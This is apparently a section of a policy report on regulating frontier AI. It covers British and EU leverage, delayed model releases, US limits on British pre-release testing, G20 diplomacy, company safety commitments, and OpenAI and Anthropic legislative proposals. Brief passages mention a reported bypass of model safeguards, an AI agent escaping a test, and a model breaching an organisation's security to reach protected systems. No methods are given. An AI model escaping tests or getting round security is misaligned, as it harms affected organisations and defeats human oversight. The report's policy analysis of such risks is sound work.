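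Access to Britain's market of about 70 million people gives it less leverage over foreign developers than the EU gets from its market of about 450 million. *From Turing to Tomorrow* warns that overly strict and broad British rules could deny people the technology without reducing global risks much, although doing nothing would leave the country with few tools to protect them. Britain does have one unusual advantage in that Google DeepMind has its headquarters in London. Parliament could impose duties directly on the staff and laboratories there, but DeepMind's American parent company could move some of the work abroad.

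Governments can also influence foreign developers through what they buy. A department could refuse to buy models that independent experts haven't tested, without needing a new law. But a developer that doesn't want the contract can ignore the condition. Governments can also encourage cooperation by offering testing expertise. The AI Security Institute (AISI) can find dangerous flaws before a release, and a developer may value that help even if no law requires it to accept.

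### Do EU rules spread around the world?

Anu Bradford, a law professor at Columbia University, coined the term "Brussels effect" for the way EU rules spread beyond Europe. In her account, a company will follow an EU standard worldwide if the market is large, its regulators are capable, its rules are strict, its customers cannot easily move to escape them, and making one product for everyone is cheaper than making two. For example, after the EU required a common charging port for phones, Apple changed the iPhone everywhere. Bradford says EU rules also spread when foreign governments copy them.

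For frontier AI, the doubtful condition is that a developer will make a single product for every market. Developers are unlikely to pay for a second training run just for Europe, so the safeguards they build in during training will usually be the same everywhere, as will the security around the model's weights. But they can easily vary access to the finished model by blocking a country, switching off a feature or restricting a licence.

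Safety frameworks are the best example of a worldwide practice that EU rules also require. The *International AI Safety Report* (2025) found that the number of companies with a framework had more than doubled that year. The EU deserves only part of the credit, because Anthropic published its first framework in September 2023, before negotiators had agreed on the AI Act. The companies that signed the Seoul commitments in 2024 had also promised to publish theirs by the Paris summit the following February. The EU's Code of Practice might still stop companies from quietly abandoning their frameworks, but that effect is hard to observe.

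The act has more clearly caused developers to publish summaries of their training content, which people outside Europe can also read. The AI Accountability Lab, a research group in Dublin, checked these summaries when enforcement began. Its *Enforcement day is here! 39 public summaries assessed, 20 still missing* found that most providers named Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages, as a source but did not say which version they had used. Readers therefore can't tell which pages were in the training data.

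Other practices apply only in the EU. For example, signatories of the Code send reports to the AI Office that regulators elsewhere don't receive. Meta went further in 2024, when its licence for the Llama 3.2 models denied companies and individuals based in the EU the right to use the versions that could process images. This is the opposite of what Bradford's theory predicts, because Meta excluded users in the EU instead of changing the product.

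Few other governments have copied the EU's threshold either. South Korea and the American states set theirs ten times higher. Even so, *From Turing to Tomorrow* considers a Brussels effect in AI more likely than a London one, because the EU's market is larger. CEPS (2026), a Brussels think tank, describes a scenario in which Europe uses trade and market access to encourage open-weight developers to release models more responsibly. That could influence a developer that also sells hosted models in Europe, but it would have little effect on one with no European business.

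### How many releases did Europe miss?

*Delays to Frontier AI in the EU and UK*, by the Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI), is the main attempt to measure how much regulation reduces Europeans' access to AI. The researchers collected 375 language model releases by Meta, Google, OpenAI and Anthropic between June 2018 and May 2026. They compared each release in the EU and Britain with the American one and used public sources to judge the most likely reason for any difference. The companies had delayed or withheld 11% of the releases in the EU and 7% in Britain.

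The dataset contains 68 delays and non-releases, apparently counting a model twice if it was affected in both Britain and the EU. The researchers tentatively attributed 56 of them mainly to regulation, usually data protection law, and nine mainly to other causes, such as a shortage of computing power or limited language support. Britain and the EU have similar data protection laws, but GovAI thinks the EU had more delays because it enforced its laws more aggressively and was slower to clarify how they applied to language models.

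GovAI found no strong evidence that the AI Act had delayed anything. But the act's rules for general-purpose models applied during only the last ten months of the study, and the Commission could not yet enforce them. John Lidiard, one of the researchers, said policymakers should take the risk of delays into account when they design AI rules (quoted in Markeviciute, 2026, *Data protection rules slow LLM rollout in Europe, study says*).

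Smith used the 7% figure to argue that regulation "is already delaying" British access to frontier models. The study offers little support for that claim. GovAI found no public release that a company had delayed or withheld in Britain or the EU in the first five months of 2026. Every model that topped Epoch AI's capabilities ranking reached Britain without delay. The only one delayed in the EU was Claude 3 Opus, whose web version arrived 71 days late, although developers there could build on it from the start. Meta also raises the averages, since it delayed or withheld about 26% of its releases in the EU and 15% in Britain.

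The study has also not gone through formal peer review, and a company that dislikes a rule has a reason to blame it in public. Simple percentages give a minor update the same weight as a flagship model. Still, the results suggest that European regulation has so far limited access only modestly, and that this effect shrank as companies and regulators gained experience. By 2026, GovAI thought American national security policy might be the greater barrier to European access.

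### How Britain lost and regained access to new models

In June 2026 the US government ordered Anthropic to suspend foreign nationals' access to its Fable 5 and Mythos 5 models, over a reported way round their safeguards. Anthropic could not check its users' nationality in real time, so it turned both models off for everyone for 18 days, according to Biometric Update's *Who sets the rules for AI agent identity and accountability?*

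American security officials were also taking more control of testing. That month, National Cyber Director Sean Cairncross and other officials told the US government's testing centre to stop publishing its assessments, according to Hindustan Times' *White House Reins In AI-Testing Unit as National-Security Concerns Grow*.

The change affected AISI on 1 September, when Anthropic released Mythos 5.1 without letting the institute test it first. According to ITPro's *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models*, this was the first time AISI had missed the pre-release evaluation of an Anthropic model. AISI's director, Henry de Zoete, told MPs that nobody outside the United States had access to the model, and that AISI had tested OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra before its release.

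The cause became clearer later that month, while Burnham was promoting AISI at the United Nations in New York. Politico reported that Cairncross's office had asked OpenAI and Anthropic not to share new models with the institute until the US government had tested them. An American official quoted in Mint's *White House wants US government review of OpenAI, Anthropic’s new AI models* said Washington wanted to secure its own systems before partners received the models. A British official confirmed the request to Bloomberg, according to Business Standard's *Donald Trump tells OpenAI, Anthropic to withhold models from UK agency*.

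The US government reversed its position within weeks. Narayan, who had lobbied for the change, announced on 12 October that AISI would be able to test the latest models. Asked how long the arrangement would last, he said a country relying on someone else's technology had to be "clear-eyed about the permanence of any outcome" (NDTV Profit's *UK To Evaluate AI Models Before Release, Reversing Trump Policy*).

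A British law guaranteeing access might have helped a little. Companies could have cited it when the White House made its request, and Washington would have had to ask them openly to break an ally's law. But American developers would probably have obeyed their own government, which can restrict their exports. A law that applied only to models on the British market would also not have covered Mythos 5.1, because Anthropic offered it only to organisations in the United States.

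### American pressure against foreign rules

The Trump administration has opposed foreign regulation of American technology companies since its first weeks. In Paris in February 2025, Vice President JD Vance called tighter foreign rules a "terrible mistake" that the United States "cannot and will not accept", in remarks reproduced in *the new ai world order emerges in paris* (2025). Ten days later, Trump signed a memorandum that prepared tariffs against countries whose taxes or rules he considered unfair to American technology companies. That June, Canada gave up its digital services tax two days after Trump broke off trade talks over it. A government planning a frontier AI law could reasonably fear the same treatment, although the tax was unrelated to AI safety.

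The administration has also used its G20 presidency to oppose new AI regulators. On the first day of a ministerial meeting in North Carolina, *The US will ask the G20 not to build anything* (Stan, 2026) reported that the US would press members not to create new AI oversight bodies. The next day, every member endorsed the non-binding Carolina Principles, according to Business Standard's *US secures G20 support for light-touch rules on AI, emerging tech*. The principles ask governments to regulate sector by sector and avoid new AI regulators.

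Britain and the EU are G20 members, so they endorsed this advice too, but it would not necessarily stop either from regulating frontier models. In the ministers' accompanying statement, the G20 members say they will build "sovereign policy frameworks" and focus new regulation on "novel technology considerations that existing frameworks cannot address". An AI agent that escapes from a test fits that description fairly well. The new regulator that British MPs want would be harder to reconcile with the principles.

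### The Manchester Compact

Burnham hopes to get round these obstacles with an international agreement, the Manchester Compact, at the G20 summit in Manchester on 27–28 November 2027. He has proposed four guardrails, on human control, openness, independent checks and public benefit, but negotiators would still have to settle difficult details such as who counts as independent and what access the checkers get.

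The AI Security Institute (AISI) is supposed to supply some of that detail. 10 Downing Street promised that the institute would publish proposed international standards before the December 2026 summit in Miami, where Britain takes over the presidency. These standards are unlikely to create legal duties. AISI said in *Towards technical best practice for frontier AI development*, published in October 2026, that it was "not seeking to mandate requirements" and hoped to help develop practices that could later inform formal standards.

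AISI already belongs to a network of ten government testing bodies, which includes those of the United States, the EU and Japan but not China. The network finished its first joint guidance in July (AI Security Institute's *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026)).

British officials are considering a two-stage process, according to a Politico report summarised in enikos.gr's *«Συμμαχία των Προθύμων» για το AI*. Countries would first agree on technical standards that AI companies could largely enforce themselves. A formal agreement on regulation would come later and would probably meet resistance from the United States, China or both.

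Trump has called worldwide AI regulation a "globalist scheme". But his administration restored AISI's access, and its new AI task force said in October that developers must report security incidents with their models, according to *US reverses course on Britain's testing of AI models, Telegraph says* (2026). The US government may therefore find the reporting guardrail easier to accept than independent checks under an international agreement.

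China also endorsed the Carolina Principles. It objects to American companies and officials deciding what counts as safe. That same week, an account affiliated with Chinese state television accused the United States of using safety limits to control AI and criticised Anthropic for withholding its most powerful models from China, according to Business Standard. China may be wary of standards from a British institute that works closely with Washington.

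Other governments have acted without either power. In September, 22 leaders called for compulsory testing before release and asked UN members to consider a new institution to set standards. Hindustan Times' *World leaders call for global oversight of frontier AI models* (2026) noted that the signatories included the leaders of Germany, Canada and Australia, but not Britain, France, the United States or China. In November, seven companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Microsoft and Mistral, signed a French text promising openness about known risks and ways to interrupt their models. The French announcement included no timetable or penalties, according to Libnanews' *International security of the AI* (2026).

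Burnham may have to rely on a similar group, which one senior figure described to Politico as a "coalition of the willing". The G20 set a precedent in 2025, when it adopted a declaration in Johannesburg that dealt with AI, without the United States taking part (Atlantic Council's *The G20 is moving forward on global AI governance*). But another declaration would not bind American developers. The coalition would have more influence if all its members required the same safety evidence before a company could sell a frontier model in their countries. *From Turing to Tomorrow* recommends that Britain align its rules for the most powerful systems with the EU's. That would be a practical place to start because developers already have to produce that evidence.

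Burnham has acknowledged that the problem cannot wait for the Manchester summit, but the G20's timetable is slow. Officials did not expect a separate AI session in Miami, and Jonathan Black, a former British G20 negotiator, told Politico that detailed talks would not begin until 2027.

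## Should a government legislate for frontier models alone, for all AI, or not yet?

An international agreement is unlikely before the Manchester summit in November 2027, so each government has to decide what to do at home. Some people want a law for frontier developers alone, others want one that covers AI in general, and a third group would rely on existing law and companies' promises for now. By late 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic were asking for binding rules on companies like themselves.

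### A law for a few companies

Chris Lehane, OpenAI's chief global affairs officer, argues in *The AI policy window is open. We need to act* (2026) that frontier safety rules should apply to "the handful of well-resourced laboratories" with the most capable systems, and not to start-ups, small developers and researchers far from the frontier. That would target the most severe risks and place little burden on anyone else.

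Competition is the main reason to make such rules compulsory. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, wrote that "the defection of one company" could put the public at risk even if the others operated safely (Stanton, 2026, *Anthropic CEO names 5 principles for AI rules as Democrats eye oversight*). A company that spends months on safety may lose customers to a rival that doesn't, so even a careful company has a reason to want the same rule for everyone.

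The usual objection is that large developers would write rules that keep out their competitors. The Next Web's *OpenAI asks Congress for mandatory national AI safety rules before it adjourns* (2026) points out that a well-funded laboratory already does everything on OpenAI's list, while a smaller company would have to build a department to comply. NDTV Profit's *OpenAI Says It's Working With Anthropic, Google On AI Safety* reports that Andrew Ferguson, chair of the Federal Trade Commission, the US competition and consumer protection agency, thinks AI companies are "asking for barriers to entry".

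Supporters can reply that a high threshold exempts almost everyone. That answers the objection for an ordinary start-up, but not for a new laboratory trying to catch up with OpenAI, which will cross the threshold long before it has OpenAI's income.

It also matters who runs the system. Demis Hassabis, who leads Google DeepMind, has proposed an industry body modelled on FINRA, through which American stockbrokers regulate themselves. *Regulating AI Well Requires Paying Down Our Regulatory Debt* (Ramzanali and Lenhart, 2026) reports that the heads of OpenAI, SpaceX and Microsoft praised the idea. A government regulator could also favour large companies, but the risk is greater if those companies help set the conditions for new entrants.

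### A law for all AI

Ramzanali and Lenhart accept that rules for a few frontier companies may be necessary, but call them "wholly incomplete". Developers collect data from the web and from data brokers, rent computers from cloud companies, and reach customers through search engines and app stores. Congress never properly regulated those markets, and Ramzanali and Lenhart call the result "regulatory debt", by analogy with the shortcuts programmers take to meet a deadline and have to fix later. They propose a new expert agency that would enforce rules on safety testing, competition and data protection together.

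The case for a broad law is that it could protect people whom a law on frontier models would not. Suppose a bank refuses a woman a loan because its scoring software treats her postcode as a sign of risk. The software may have needed less than a billionth of the compute that would make it a frontier model, so a frontier law would not require anyone to test it or explain the decision to her. The same is true of much of the software employers use to sort job applications. Nobody has reliably measured the total harm from AI, but most of it so far has plausibly come from uses like these.

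The main objection to a broad law is that it takes too long. The EU put rules for frontier models and rules for uses such as recruitment in one act. The Commission proposed the rules for uses first, but they will start more than two years after the frontier duties. Standards for thousands of products took much longer to write than a code for a few dozen companies.

People who want a broad law can answer that it could be introduced in stages. An agency could begin with the most harmful uses, and existing regulators could handle some of the rest. That is a good answer, but legislators would first have to agree on the agency. The US Congress has repeatedly failed to pass even a national privacy law, although Shobita Parthasarathy, a professor of public policy at the University of Michigan, told Stanton that there was some hope of one in the new Congress.

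### No new law yet

In 1980 the British scholar David Collingridge described a problem with controlling any new technology. Early on, a government can still change the technology's course but doesn't know what harm it will do. By the time the harm is clear, so many people depend on the technology that changing it is difficult and expensive. People who want to wait before legislating on AI think the lack of knowledge is still the more serious half of the problem. The EU's 2021 bill supports their view, because it contained no rules for general-purpose models and ChatGPT appeared nineteen months later.

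Some proposals under discussion also rely on tests that don't exist yet. Amodei wants a regulator to block models that pass certain capability thresholds without matching improvements in safety. Pankit Desai, who runs the security company Sequretek, objects that the measures are still in development and that nobody can enforce such a rule "until they exist" (*Cyber experts question Anthropic CEO Amodei's proposals for AI regulation*, Business Standard). The policy writer Anton Leicht expects governments to try to slow AI down at some point, but writes that "no one knows what that means" in practice (*Putting Pacing Into Practice*, 2026).

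Those who would wait add that negligence, computer misuse and consumer protection laws already apply to AI companies, a position close to that of British ministers. They also fear that strict rules would send investment abroad or let China catch up. So far, regulation has delayed only a modest share of model releases in Europe. *How to pace the US frontier* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026) argues that slowing American companies would also slow Chinese ones, which would have less capable models to learn from and less to steal. This is probably true of companies that copy American work, but an American slowdown would not slow a Chinese company that made its own discoveries.

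In *Policy on the AI Exponential*, Amodei (2026) concedes that it was hard to design the right policies when the effects of AI were not yet visible. But he argues that in the several years Congress may need to act, AI could go from a toy to something more capable than most experts. A government that waits for clear evidence may therefore get its law several years too late.

But Leicht also argues that the lack of good mechanisms is a reason to design them now, because policymakers will otherwise adopt a flawed version later. Waiting can also be a rigid policy if it stops others from acting. Doug Fiefia, whose Utah bill the White House opposed, made this point about a proposed three-year freeze on state laws, saying, "Three years is a lifetime in AI" (Keith, 2026, *Panelists Debate Federal Preemption as States Take Lead on AI Regulation*).

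The case for delaying legislation is strongest for limits that depend on a good measure of danger, and weak for duties such as incident reporting, which would produce some of the evidence that people want to wait for.

### How far have companies kept their promises?

Relying on voluntary commitments makes sense only if companies keep them. In 2023 and 2024, sixteen companies made eight commitments to the White House, including testing models before release and protecting model weights from theft. *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (2025) turned these commitments into a detailed scoring rubric and gave credit only for conduct a company had made public.

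OpenAI scored highest at 83% and Apple lowest at 13%, with an average of 53%. All six members of the Frontier Model Forum, the industry body for the largest developers, scored at least 60%. Companies did worst on protecting model weights, averaging 17%, and eleven scored zero.

These scores measure disclosure as much as conduct. A company might protect its weights well and say nothing about it, since a public description could help thieves. But the study is still evidence against relying on promises, because two years later the public could not tell whether the companies had kept them. The researchers blame vague wording and the lack of any mechanism to monitor the commitments.

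The Seoul commitments of 2024 were more specific, because they required each signatory to publish a safety framework by a set date. Twenty companies eventually signed, but only twelve had frameworks by the end of 2025.

*Evaluating AI Companies' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) scored those twelve frameworks against 65 criteria drawn from risk management in industries where accidents can kill. The scores ranged from 8% to 35%. Most frameworks did not give a numerical limit on acceptable risk or say at what capability the company would stop development. The scores show that a company could keep its promise to publish a framework without committing itself to much. They do not measure broken promises, because the Seoul text did not demand everything an aviation or nuclear regulator might.

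A company can also withdraw a promise when keeping it puts the company at a disadvantage. In February 2026 Anthropic rewrote its policy and dropped its pledge to pause development if it lacked adequate safeguards. Semafor reported that the company would no longer pause if it did not have a significant lead over a competitor. Anthropic's reasoning is understandable, because a pause by one company does little good if a less careful rival takes over. But the same reasoning makes one company's promise unreliable when competition is close, which is when the public most needs it.

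Anthropic later slowed down anyway. It delayed the main training of its next model from November 2026 to January 2027, and now waits 14 days before using a new frontier model for research into making future models more capable. Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker* objects that nobody outside the company saw the original date or can check the new one. Safety research is exempt from the 14-day rule, and the company itself decides which work qualifies.

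OpenAI and Anthropic have both promised to let independent evaluators work inside the company with access similar to an employee's. In *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, the blogger thezvi welcomes the evaluators but reports that neither company has given them the full access it promised, partly to protect intellectual property. A law could set how much secrecy is reasonable instead of leaving that decision to the company, as a voluntary scheme does.

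### What would compliance cost?

The best-known European estimates of compliance costs cover high-risk uses of AI, not frontier models. The European Commission paid for a study led by CEPS, a Brussels think tank, and used it in proposing the AI Act in 2021. For an average high-risk system costing €170,000, the Commission expected the requirements to add €6,000 to €7,000, and checks on compliance another €3,000 to €7,500. Together these would add 5% to 9% to the price.

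The Center for Data Innovation, a think tank, published a much higher estimate that year. It estimated that the act would cost the European economy €31 billion over five years and that a small company with one high-risk system might pay up to €400,000. Much of the difference between the estimates comes from the cost of setting up a quality management system, which many companies in regulated industries already have. CEPS researchers replied that the center had applied worst-case figures too widely. Neither sponsor was neutral, since the center belongs to a foundation whose funders include large technology companies, and the Commission wanted its law passed.

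The American industry's estimate of the cost of state AI laws doesn't separate out frontier rules either, but a rough calculation can suggest what they might cost. Suppose a developer needs 20 extra staff at $500,000 each and a $5 million audit, for a total of $15 million a year. Under the FRONTIER Act, a company could enter the middle tier by spending $1 billion on AI over three years, or about $333 million a year. Compliance would add 4.5% to that. A company in the top tier spends at least ten times as much, so even if its compliance cost three times as much, it would add less than 1.5%.

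These numbers are invented, but the burden would probably be small for the largest developers and heavier, relative to revenue, for a challenger. A challenger might have sales of only $17 million a year, so the same $15 million would take nearly all its revenue. It would then depend on investors to pay for compliance, as they already pay for chips. A government could reduce this problem by paying for the first audits or sharing test methods, without exempting a dangerous model because its developer is small.

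### Have the first laws changed what developers do?

There is little evidence so far. Anthropic wrote a Frontier Compliance Framework for California's SB 53, separate from its own safety policy. Thezvi takes this as a sign that a company can submit one document for the law and keep a different one "for real". A more charitable explanation is that a company will promise only what it is certain to do if it can be fined for breaking its published framework. Either way, California can enforce the legal document, which may be the less ambitious of the two.

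The clearest changes in Europe are in disclosure, including early incident reports to the Commission and published summaries of training data. Safety frameworks and outside testing existed before either law applied.

Neither law prevented the incidents of 2026. But the Commission could not impose fines until that August, and one summer of incidents is too little evidence to judge a law that mainly requires disclosure. The effects will be hard to measure even with more time, because nearly all the leading American developers are subject to both laws and there is no similar group of unregulated companies to compare them with.

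### What OpenAI and Anthropic now want

OpenAI has changed its position several times. In 2024 it opposed SB 1047, the Californian bill that Newsom vetoed. By March 2025 the leading AI companies had moved from "begging for regulation" to arguing for growth and competition with China, according to Axios (2025). In September 2026 OpenAI's Lehane asked Congress to pass mandatory national rules before the session ended. He also endorsed four Californian bills, some of which OpenAI had lobbied against, according to NDTV's *In Shift, OpenAI Calls For US Regulations On Most Powerful AI Models*.

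Anthropic has supported transparency laws for longer, and in 2026 it asked for much more. Its June framework would require developers to test for catastrophic risks, use external evaluators and disclose incidents. Amodei compared these tests to the inspections an aircraft must pass, according to The Decoder's *Dario Amodei's new essay reads like a Cold War playbook*. *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026), published on 30 November, went further and proposed five principles for legislation. The table compares his proposals with OpenAI's.

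| | OpenAI | Anthropic |
|---|---|---|
| Companies covered | A handful of frontier laboratories | Frontier companies only |
| Testing | Common tests and independent assessment | Tests by a government agency or licensed body; evaluators inside every frontier company |
| Power to block a model | None for the evaluator in the June 2026 plan; in November, calls for ways to restrict or shut down dangerous systems | Yes, covering releases, training and internal use |
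| Speed of development | Shared standards for when to slow or stop | A first waiting period of 60 to 90 days before a much more capable model helps build its successors; capability thresholds set by an agency |
| State laws | Supported until Congress acts | Free to go further than federal law in most areas |
| Liability for harm | No proposal in September | Existing liability stays, even for companies that comply |

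Diario TI's *Amodei pide leyes para frenar la IA de frontera* reports that Anthropic's waiting period would not apply to safety work. Amodei wants to stop AI systems from building their own successors without human involvement, but he opposes a complete pause. Representative Casar considers the plan too weak for that reason and responded by promoting his ban on superintelligence (Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown, Experts and Lawmakers Warn*).

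The Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) notes that OpenAI's testing plan would let a developer release its model if the federal testing centre missed a deadline. A shortage of government staff could then be enough to make the test meaningless. The institute also suggests that, with only about five frontier laboratories, government testers might be faster and more independent than a new industry of private assessors.

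In his September statement, Lehane called for developers to promptly notify an organisation in writing if their model gets past the organisation's security and reaches protected systems or confidential information. His proposal would fill one gap that the Medicare breach exposed.

In Congress, OpenAI supports the Obernolte–Trahan framework and a Senate proposal led by the Republicans John Thune and Ted Cruz and the Democrat Amy Klobuchar. NDTV Profit quotes Lehane as saying he would back "whatever we can get through". That flexibility could help a bill pass, but it makes it hard to know which provisions OpenAI would defend if other companies tried to remove them.

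### Why would a company ask for regulation?

A company might ask for a law because it worries about the risks, wants careless rivals to face the same costs, or expects to gain from the rules, and it can have more than one of these motives. Amodei (2026) acknowledges in *We Must Pace the Frontier* that people have accused Anthropic of seeking regulatory capture, which means getting a regulator to serve the companies it supervises.

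Anthropic's commercial interests give grounds for suspicion. Its shares began trading on 19 November, eleven days before Amodei's essay. Tech Trenches found that the company had already disclosed the training delay in October, listing it as a commercial risk in its filing for investors. Amodei also wants tighter controls on chip sales to China and a crackdown on using American models to train others. These measures may well improve security, but they would also hurt Chinese developers that sell cheaper models.

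OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, helps fund Leading the Future, a political group that campaigns against state AI rules. Stan (2026), in *AI lobbying is not about the rules. It is about the venue*, contrasts this with OpenAI's support for action by the states. Brockman is spending his own money and can disagree with his company's policy, but a legislator who hears from both will reasonably wonder which represents OpenAI's interests.

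Concern about risk better explains other parts of the proposals. A company that only wanted protection would probably ask for one light federal law that replaced stricter state laws and shielded it from lawsuits. Amodei rejects both the replacement and the shield, and would let officials block his own company's training runs. But the proposal places little burden on Anthropic until Congress acts. If legislators weakened the power to block models and Anthropic kept supporting the bill, the commercial explanation would be more convincing.

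Noah (2026), in *There’s a Right Way to Regulate AI—and a Very Wrong Way*, wants regulation but warns against letting Anthropic and OpenAI design it. Jolyen, in *OpenAI Executive Proposes AI Policy Agenda Ahead of 2028 U.S. Election*, reports that Kate Brennan of the AI Now Institute questioned OpenAI's support for safety standards because the company had opposed earlier ones. Legislators can use the companies' technical knowledge without accepting their judgement on who should supervise them.

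### What to pass first

The record of voluntary commitments is the best argument against doing nothing. Companies often kept the promises that suited them, outsiders could check only some of the others, and at least one company dropped an important pledge when competition made it a disadvantage. Existing law can punish some harms after they happen, but it seldom gives officials information beforehand.

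That supports starting with a narrow law on access for testers, incident reporting and whistleblower protection. It would place little burden on the largest companies and would still be useful if the present thresholds turned out to be wrong. Powers to block a model are harder to design, but a legislature could create an emergency power for clear cases now and wait for better measurements before setting routine limits.

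Even some critics of heavy regulation accept a federal law in principle. Writing for the Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, Londono (2026) thinks in *The Good, the Bad, and the Uncertain* that a federal law could benefit both consumers and industry if it replaced the differing state laws. Much of the dispute in the United States is therefore about whether the federal government or the states should make the rules.

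If a government legislates only for frontier models at first, politicians may treat AI as dealt with and leave loan applicants and job seekers unprotected. California's experience is mildly reassuring. A year after passing SB 53, its legislature approved the four bills that OpenAI endorsed, including one on chatbots for children and one on auditors' independence. The Next Web reported that Newsom had signed two of them by 10 September.
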